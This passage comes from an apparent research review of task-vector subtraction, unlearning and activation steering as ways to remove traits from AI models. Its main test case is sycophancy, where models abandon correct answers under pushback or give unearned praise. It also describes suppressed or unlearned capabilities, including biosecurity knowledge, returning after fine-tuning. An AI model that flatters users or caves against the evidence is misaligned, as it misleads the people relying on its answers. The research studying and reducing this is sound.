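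Subtracting several skills at once did more damage to the remaining skills. For two skills, Wang and colleagues used α = −0.71 for each, which made the combined edit about as long as one full vector. Both targets fell to 0%, but the remaining skills also fell, to an average of 10%. When they subtracted three or more, every skill they tested failed. Subtracting two vectors one after the other at full strength also made all four tested skills fail, including one that still worked perfectly after the first subtraction.

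Making the two vectors exactly orthogonal didn't help. The edit still destroyed the control skill at full strength, and although half strength spared it, the two targets still had success rates between 15% and 40%. Two edits that are safe separately may be unsafe together, so a developer who subtracts two traits needs to test the combination.

### Why the angle between vectors didn't predict the damage

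The ten skill vectors were already nearly at right angles to each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011 (range 0.003 to 0.018). Wang and colleagues also tested three other groups of tasks, whose vectors were about as close to right angles, yet average success on the control skills ranged from 5.8% to 61.7% across the four groups. Among pairs of skills in the original group, cosine similarity had almost no correlation with damage (−0.03).

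Cosine similarity could hardly have predicted anything here because it barely varied. It also compares two sets of weight changes, whereas damage depends on how one set affects the network when it handles another task. Yoshida and colleagues' τJp measures this directly for linearized models. Wang and colleagues tried a related measure, the effect of a small step on another task's loss, but it also predicted poorly, with a correlation of −0.07. This may be because a small step reveals little about a full-strength edit, and loss on single predictions reveals little about errors that build up during a task.

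The team suspects that overlap in behavior matters more. In one group, every task is to pick up an object and put it in a basket. Subtraction suppressed three of the four targets there, but success on the control skills fell to 5.8%. If the team is right, two traits could be hard to separate even when their vectors are at right angles. But this is only a hypothesis, and the team has no measure of overlap that predicts damage across groups.

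Subtraction also suppressed target skills in other robot models. In OpenVLA, a policy with a much larger language model, it cut success to 0% on all three skills that the unedited policy performed well. The success rate on OpenVLA's other skills fell only from 60% to 51%, although the paper describes them as poorly protected because of the 51% figure. In π0.5, subtraction suppressed all four targets it was tried on, but average success on control skills fell from about 99% to 55%.

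For the middle drawer, Wang and colleagues avoided part of the damage by subtracting only the changes to the vision and language parts of the policy, leaving the part that produces movements alone. This gave the same suppression and, at full strength, raised success on three control skills from 38% to 70%.

Training can be more selective than subtraction. One method, gradient difference, raises the loss on the drawer task while continuing to train on the others. It removed the drawer skill and left the other nine at 88%, compared with 74% for subtraction and 93% for the unedited policy. Two other training methods did worse than subtraction. One, which also trained on the other skills, left them at 66%, and plain gradient ascent left them at 0%. The comparison tested the removal of only one skill. Subtraction's advantage is that it needs no further data or training once the expert has been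 trained.

### Forgetting books and news articles

Research on unlearning, the removal of particular training data from a model, offers a more direct test in language models. The resulting model is usually compared with one retrained without that data. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on news articles or on the Harry Potter books and related wiki pages. They then tried eight methods of removing the books or some of the articles.

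The task-vector method was to train the model further on the text to be forgotten until it overfitted, then subtract the resulting weight change at full strength. The table compares this with three other methods. Copying measures how closely the model's continuations of passages from that text match the original. Recall measures how well the model answers questions about the text, and retained knowledge measures how well it answers questions about material it should keep. All scores run from 0 to 100.

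| Model | News: copying | News: recall | News: retained | Books: copying | Books: recall | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Task vector subtracted | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Probabilities subtracted | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Preference training | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
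| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

In *MUSE*, subtracting the task vector preserved other knowledge but removed very little of the targeted material. The model could still recite the books almost perfectly, and it answered questions about the news it was meant to forget slightly better than before. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which describes task vectors as especially effective at removing memorized text and as sharply reducing other knowledge.

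One possible reason is that the model already knew the text too well. Further training on books it can recite teaches it little, so the vector may contain little of the weight changes that originally stored them. This would fit Ilharco and colleagues' finding that subtraction works better when fine-tuning improves performance more. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) offers the related hypothesis that when a vector comes from a model that already contains the data, the signal of that data becomes entangled with everything else the model has learned. Either problem could arise when someone trains an already sycophantic chat model to be more sycophantic and subtracts the change.

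The results of Who's Harry Potter, a method that subtracts probabilities, complicate this explanation. The method uses the same overfitted model but leaves the weights unchanged. For each possible next token, it measures how much the extra training raised the probability, then lowers the original probability by a multiple of that amount. It cut copying of the books from 99.8 to 18.0, with little loss of retained knowledge. The extra training must therefore have changed the model's outputs in a useful way, even though subtracting the weight changes did not reverse the effect. The multiple may also have been larger than 1, whereas Lee and colleagues subtracted the task vector only at full strength, so a stronger subtraction might have removed more.

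Later work reports better results for task vectors. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the single coefficient with a separate one for each weight. It tests this on TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget facts about some of 200 fictional authors. The advantage was small when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 1% of the data. On harder versions, the method scored better than competitors on both forgetting and retained knowledge, and outperformed methods that train the model to forget. The poor result in *MUSE* is therefore evidence against only one simple way of subtracting a vector.

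### Masked or erased

A model that no longer shows a behavior may still be capable of it. An edit can *mask* a skill by blocking its use while leaving most of what the network learned in place. A model whose skill is only masked should recover it after a small amount of training, much faster than a model without the skill could learn it.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained three policies on drawer demonstrations: the unedited policy, one with the drawer vector subtracted, and the shared starting model, which had never learned the drawer skill.

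| Training steps | Vector subtracted | Never learned the skill | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| 500 | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 80% | 95% |

After 250 training steps, the edited policy opened the drawer in 17 of 20 runs, while the starting model failed every time. Since both began at 0%, the edited policy must have kept something that helped it relearn. The edited and unedited policies also had very similar internal activity on the drawer task, with an average similarity score of 0.89 out of 1. That comparison had no baseline, so it adds only a little support.

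The result suggests masking but doesn't establish it. It covers one skill and one training run, and the three drawer vectors trained with the same settings had very different effects when subtracted. The evidence for masking also comes from a single checkpoint, because the starting model had caught up by step 500.

Another problem is that the relearning test compared the edited policy with the starting model, which lacked training on the other nine skills. The edited policy still had many of those skills, so it could already move the arm and handle objects in the same simulated setting. That alone could help it learn to open a drawer. A fairer comparison would use a policy trained on the other nine skills but never on the drawer. Wang and colleagues trained such a policy to compare subtraction with other removal methods, but didn't include it in the relearning test.

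*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies unlearning in databases of linked facts, applies the same further training to the edited model and to a model retrained without the forgotten facts, then compares how much each recovers. Only the difference between the two counts as a failure to forget.

Fine-tuning a language model can bring back material it has unlearned even when the new data doesn't contain that material, an effect called benign relearning. *BLUR* (2025) tested fine-tuning data that overlapped to varying degrees with the removed material. All of it partly reversed the unlearning, and data with more overlap reversed more of it. In one example, models that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge from medical articles recovered some of it after training on general-purpose text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures mainly to syntactic similarity between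 the new data and the forgotten material. If this also applies to traits, ordinary chat data with no sycophantic examples could revive sycophancy, as long as its replies resemble the old sycophantic ones in form.

Recovery isn't inevitable. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model, then retrained it on two of them. On the other three topics, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000, so it recovered little beyond what it was taught again. A competing method designed to resist relearning did much worse in another of the paper's tests, where its score for forgotten knowledge rose to 58%. *BLADE* (2026) reports that one pass of retraining on the forgotten data itself partly undid the unlearning for both its own method and a strong competitor. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge had only been masked, since a model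 that had never seen the data would also learn from it.

These methods train a model to forget, so their results don't show how well the effects of subtraction last. For sycophancy, a relearning test would need a comparison model that never acquired the trait, because ordinary chat data may contain flattering replies that would teach any model to flatter. Someone who has the subtracted vector can reverse the subtraction without retraining by adding the vector back. In the robot experiments, doing this with weights stored at 32-bit precision restored the original weights exactly.

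A suppressed trait can also return during a long conversation, without any change to the weights. Baines and colleagues lowered Llama's openness in three ways and followed it over 15 turns. Openness fell at first but drifted back toward its usual level when they used a system prompt instruction, whereas it stayed low throughout when they used an adapter or limited the model's internal activity. They hadn't matched the three methods for strength, so the stronger edits might just have had more room to drift before anyone noticed.

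## Sycophancy as a test case

A developer can aim to eliminate toxicity because few prompts call for a toxic reply. The target for sycophancy is less simple, because a good model still agrees with users who are right, praises good work, and gives up a wrong answer when someone objects. An edit that makes a model less agreeable in general can therefore do well on a sycophancy test while making the model worse.

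### Three measures that can move separately

One common test of sycophancy adds a user's opinion to a question and counts how often the model agrees with it. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

Many of these tests use a forced choice between lettered options, which makes scoring easy, but models can favor particular letters. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 27B had a 93% bias toward option A, so they asked every question with the options in both orders. Their questions came from philosophy, where there is often no agreed answer. An agreement rate near 50% may be harmless on such questions, because a model whose answers don't depend on the user's view can still match it about half the time by chance.

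In pushback tests, the model answers and the user then objects. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) used the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", which contains no evidence. The *cave rate* is the share of right answers that the model abandons after the objection. Tests of unearned praise compare a model's feedback on the same work under different framings, for example with and without a note that the user wrote it.

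A model can do well on one measure of sycophancy and badly on another. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only questions that a model answered correctly with the options in both orders. After pushback without content, Gemma-2-9B-it gave up its answer on 0.8% of these questions, its lowest rate in any condition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up its answer on 38.6%, compared with 32.8% when the user simply stated a wrong opinion.

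A model can also concede to a user without changing its answer. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B abandoned its correct answer 19.7% of the time. Another 80.0% of the time, it opened with a concession such as "You're right" but kept its correct answer. Nearly all of these replies would count as sycophantic if measured by concessions, but only about one in five if measured by changed answers. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) likewise separates reversals of correct answers from apologies.

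*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) provides some evidence that the differences are not only in scoring. It reports that sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement lie along distinct directions in a model's internal activity. If fine-tunes also keep them separate, subtracting a vector trained on inflated essay feedback might reduce praise without changing how often the model caves.

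A vector trained on eagerness to please might also fail to capture deference on factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four frontier models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases, so the prospect of the user's approval doesn't seem to be the main cause.

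### Removal can fail in two ways

After an edit, the model may still give in to users who are wrong, or it may stop agreeing with users who are right. The table shows how three simple habits would change the accuracy of a model that gets 70% of two-option questions right when nobody states an opinion.

| Habit | Accuracy when the user is wrong | Accuracy when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always side with the user | 0% | 100% |
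| Ignore the user | 70% | 70% |
| Always contradict the user | 100% | 0% |

A test that includes only wrong users would rank a contrarian model first. Adding users who are right would reveal the problem, but a sycophantic model also scores higher with those users because it agrees with them. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a test with simulated students, GPT-4.1-nano answered 68% of questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose by as much as 14.7 points when the student suggested the right answer. An edit that made the model ignore students would remove that gain without making it contrarian. If accuracy fell below 68% when students suggested the right answer, that would be clear evidence of over-correction.

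Ignoring objections isn't ideal either, since they can prompt a model to find its own mistakes. Lee measured the correction rate, the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after pushback. The result depended heavily on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 general-knowledge questions.

| Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
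|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With short replies, pushback seems to do slight harm, though the loss is too small to distinguish from zero. With long replies, the model caves more often but corrects itself more than three times as often, so the same pushback helps. If the model starts with accuracy a, caves on a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones, then

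change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Pushback helps when a is below c / (c + k). For the long replies, that threshold is 76%, and Qwen3-4B started at 66%.

Lee then tried to reduce caving by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. In Qwen3-4B, this made the model less likely to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. With a starting accuracy of about 66%, eliminating caving added 4.0 points and the lost corrections removed 4.2, so accuracy stayed about the same. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Buchan, in which a sycophancy direction suppressed agreement with correct users as well.

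Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points when steering was applied only if a classifier predicted, from internal activity, that the model's first answer was right. Using the answers' actual correctness instead of the classifier's predictions raised accuracy by 6.9 points. A subtracted task vector cannot be applied selectively like this, because it changes the weights for every prompt.

These steering tests made Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning, which may have exaggerated the conflict. A probe trained to detect when the model would correct a wrong answer also helped predict when it would abandon a right one, but only when replies were short. Caving and self-correction may therefore be easier to separate in a model that can reason before it answers.

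Comparisons between models show a similar trade-off. Shapira and colleagues gave models a conflicting claim, correct in half the cases, and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the claim came from the trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5's lower rate with users suggests that it is much less sycophantic, but it also ignored the trustworthy source nearly three quarters of the time.

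The same thing happened in attempts to reduce sycophancy within one model, using system prompts and, for the open models, steering. Larger drops in deference to the user went with larger drops in deference to the trustworthy source, with a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

### An agreeableness adapter and its control

Agreeableness looks like a convenient proxy for sycophancy, and *Persona Cartography* reports that changing a model's agreeableness affects its sycophancy. Baines and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct apologized to users whose objections were wrong. The agreeableness amplifier changed this rate, but the control adapter, trained to leave all five personality traits unremarkable, changed it almost as much.

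Suppose the amplifier adapter raised the rate by 20 points and the control adapter raised it by 17. Only 3 points would then be specific to agreeableness, so subtracting the amplifier would mostly reverse a side effect of the training procedure. If the two adapters had moved the rate in opposite directions, the effect specific to agreeableness would be larger than the amplifier's total effect.

Baines and colleagues don't know why the control isn't neutral. Telling the model not to vary on the traits may change how it responds, or another part of the pipeline may be responsible. Either way, subtracting the control from the amplifier would remove much of this shared effect.

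The apology rate is also a narrow measure. It covers only cases where the user is wrong, so a model that never apologized to anyone would get a perfect score. It may count replies like those of OLMo-2, which concede in words but keep the right answer.

Agreeableness may not be a reliable proxy for sycophancy in every model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) prompted 13 open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, to adopt agreeable and disagreeable personas. High agreeableness generally went with more sycophancy, but some models showed no relationship or the reverse. An adapter could behave differently from a prompted persona, but a developer should still check the relationship in her own model before subtracting anything.

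### Editing one weight matrix

Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reduced sycophancy without any fine-tune. He edited a single matrix in one of the model's MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Singular value decomposition writes such a matrix as a sum of simple parts, from strongest to weakest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The first part responds to inputs along the direction v₁ and produces output along u₁, with strength σ₁. Compressing it means lowering σ₁, and amplifying it means raising σ₁. With one dominant part, the edited matrix can be written as

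W(α) = W + ασ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

so α = −0.5 halves that part and α = −1 deletes it. This is a straight line through weight space, like the one for a task vector. But the direction comes from the finished model's own weights, so the method needs no sycophantic examples.

In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël tested eleven open models from six architectural families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In ten of them, compressing the dominant part of one matrix steadily reduced how often the model chose the user's option in a forced choice, with reductions of 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

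The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this failure from the singular values of the model's weights, which suggested that the behavior was spread over many directions. Mistral-7B-v0.3 was also the only model in the set that uses sliding-window attention in every layer, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. The correct prediction is good evidence for the method, but a single failure can't show whether the architecture was the cause.

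These results show steady control in both directions, but they don't show that the response is linear or symmetric. The 18-point rise and the reductions came from different kinds of prompts, so we can't use them to separate the response into odd and even parts.

A forced-choice sycophancy rate can also fall for reasons other than the removal of sycophancy. If damage made a model guess between two options, a rate of 90% would fall to 50%. Guessing can't explain the 77-point reduction, which leaves a rate of at most 23%, but a habit of contradicting the user could. The rate of agreement with users who are right would help to detect that habit, but neither of Noël's abstracts gives it.

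Noël reports that strong compression causes nonlinear losses of capability. He proposes keeping the size of α far below 1 divided by each layer's signal-to-noise ratio, which he computes from the weights alone. For a ratio of 5, that means well below 0.2. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning. The improvement makes it unlikely that general damage explains the drop in sycophancy, but the model could still be too reluctant to accept a correction.

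*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses a classifier trained to detect sycophancy to pick out about 3% of the MLP neurons in Gemma-2, across several layers. Further training changes only those neurons. Both methods are based on the assumption that a small part of the network matters most, but this one does not require that part to lie in a single layer.

### When a small edit also weakens useful updating

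A small edit that leaves benchmark scores intact can still affect more than sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues identified a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell substantially, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't used to choose the weights, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the models also became less likely to revise their answers when given good reasons, such as a correction from a reliable source.

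They had chosen the weights using only sycophantic behavior, so the loss suggests that the two behaviors share some mechanisms. A control task like MMLU would not reveal this loss.

Training against sycophancy can cause the same problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization to teach models to keep a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one. They then measured how often the models gave in to the user and how often they corrected a wrong answer after seeing a reference note with real evidence. A second version of the training also included examples of updating on evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points.

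| Test set | Pressure training only: giving in | Pressure training only: updating | Both kinds of training: giving in | Both kinds of training: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

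Pressure training made the model give in less on all four test sets, but on fact-checking it reduced useful updating by even more. Adding examples of good updating fixed this and improved both behaviors on three of the four sets. On numerical reasoning, it restored updating but made the model give in more than before.

The results varied between models. Qwen3-8B gave in only 17.1% of the time before training, averaged over the four sets, and pressure training raised that rate on all four. When a model already resists pressure, an edit may have little room to improve it and more room to make it worse.

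These fine-tunes added resistance to pressure, whereas negation would subtract a tendency to give in, so the figures don't apply directly to negation. The choice of training examples probably matters in both cases. If a sycophancy vector comes only from replies that abandon correct answers, it may include a general readiness to change one's mind, and subtracting the vector would reduce that readiness too. This is a reason to include the same justified corrections in both halves of an opposite pair.

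Ma and colleagues also found that the neurons and attention heads that drive the two behaviors overlapped considerably, and that the corresponding steering directions were positively aligned. Making the directions orthogonal before steering helped somewhat on the misconceptions set, but how much it helped depended on the model.

### What activation steering adds

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations instead of changing its weights. The vector is usually the same for every prompt, while the effect of a weight change depends on the input, so results from the two methods aren't directly comparable. But researchers have tested steering both to increase and to reduce sycophancy, and in more detail than weight changes.

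Kelkar and colleagues compared ready-made vectors for general roles with a vector built specifically from sycophantic and honest answers. They measured the log-odds of choosing the answer that matched the user's opinion. On average, the vectors for three critical roles (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) reduced these log-odds by 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and by 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B.

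Conformist roles did not produce a matching increase. In Gemma, steering toward a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator raised the log-odds by only 0.03 on average. Gemma started at an agreement rate of 59.7%, so it had plenty of room to rise. Qwen started at 84%, which left less room, and the pacifist vector made it repeat itself endlessly.

This shows that the name of a trait is a poor guide to what its vector does. It isn't a failure of negation, because a peacekeeper vector is not a skeptic vector with the sign reversed. The names of two other critical roles, scientist and contrarian, were also poor guides. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy by steering toward these roles in Gemma but away from them in Qwen.

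Some of the reduction in Qwen may not be caused by the roles. Random vectors of the same strength lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 across vectors. The reductions from the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than that average. In Gemma, random vectors had almost no effect.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* checked for over-correction by giving Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. Qwen answered all 16 correctly without steering, and did so again when steered with the skeptic, the judge or the purpose-built vector. An earlier version of the abstract said that the purpose-built vector reduced accuracy when users were right. The later check found no such reduction, but it was too small to rule one out. With no errors on eight true claims, the real error rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

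A single direction can also control sycophancy without being its whole cause. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic or not. Each question had a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal one, and they defined the margin as the sycophantic answer's average log-probability per token minus the normal answer's. The sycophantic instruction raised the margin from −0.15 to 0.25.

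They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of its internal state with those from the other run. They made all replacements at layer 20, on the answer tokens.

| What they replaced | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|
| The component along the sycophancy direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that component | 48.5% |
| The complete state | 80.8% |

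These are three separate experiments, so the first two figures aren't shares of the third, even though they nearly add up to it. The direction clearly mattered, but the rest of the state mattered more. Even replacing the whole state left about a fifth of the effect, perhaps because later layers could still attend to the instruction in the prompt.

The counts of connections inside the network are consistent with this. About 3,000 connections were enough to carry nearly the full effect of steering, which lowered the model's sycophancy score, as rated by a judge, from 80 to 39. Reproducing most of the sycophancy that came from the instruction took about 100,000. Noël may likewise have found a place where an edit controls sycophancy, even if ordinary sycophancy also depends on much else. The steering experiment covers only one model, which was instructed to be sycophantic, so it doesn't show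 how a chat model's everyday deference works.

Subtracting more of a sycophancy direction can damage a model's general ability, as it can with task vectors. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) tested this in three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A stronger constant subtraction weakened the push toward the user's view but also lowered the models' general ability. Telling the models to answer objectively increased the push by 8% to 29%.

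Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, tried to make control steadier by multiplying the model's activations instead of adding a vector to them. From 200 pairs of prompts, they found the 100 or 150 directions that varied most between sycophantic and honest cases. They multiplied activations in those directions by β² and the remaining activations by β, so the sycophancy-related part was scaled by β relative to the rest. A β of 1 leaves the model unchanged. Raising β to as much as 1.8 made the model more honest, and lowering it to as little as 0.5 made it more sycophantic.

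They compared this with four other methods on three models and three sets of questions. The first two numeric columns show the largest average change each method achieved, in percentage points. The Spearman correlation in the last column is 1 if the behavior always moves in the intended direction as the control setting increases, even if the steps are uneven.

| Method | Largest fall in sycophancy | Largest rise in sycophancy | Spearman correlation |
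|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a sycophancy vector | 13.2 | 11.4 | −0.12 |
| Rotating activity | 2.0 | 13.2 | −0.29 |
| Soft projection | 9.6 | 5.6 | −0.23 |
| Examples in the prompt | 13.4 | 5.0 | 0.46 |
| Scaling with β | 15.4 | 14.5 | 0.92 |

Adding a vector could change sycophancy by a similar amount, but the effect varied unpredictably with the vector's strength. On one set of questions, Gemma's rate of honest answers was 38% at a strength of 80, 13% at 120 and 23% at 180. A developer who tested only one of these strengths could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the vector does.

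The new method gave much steadier control. Its maximum changes in the two directions were nearly equal, but this doesn't show that the effect is symmetric, because 0.5 and 1.8 aren't equally far from 1. Chen and colleagues warn that a model pushed too far toward honesty may reject valid opinions. But they score a reply as honest when the model keeps the option it preferred on its own, and as sycophantic when it switches to a different option the user suggested. A model that had begun to reject correct suggestions would therefore score as more honest.
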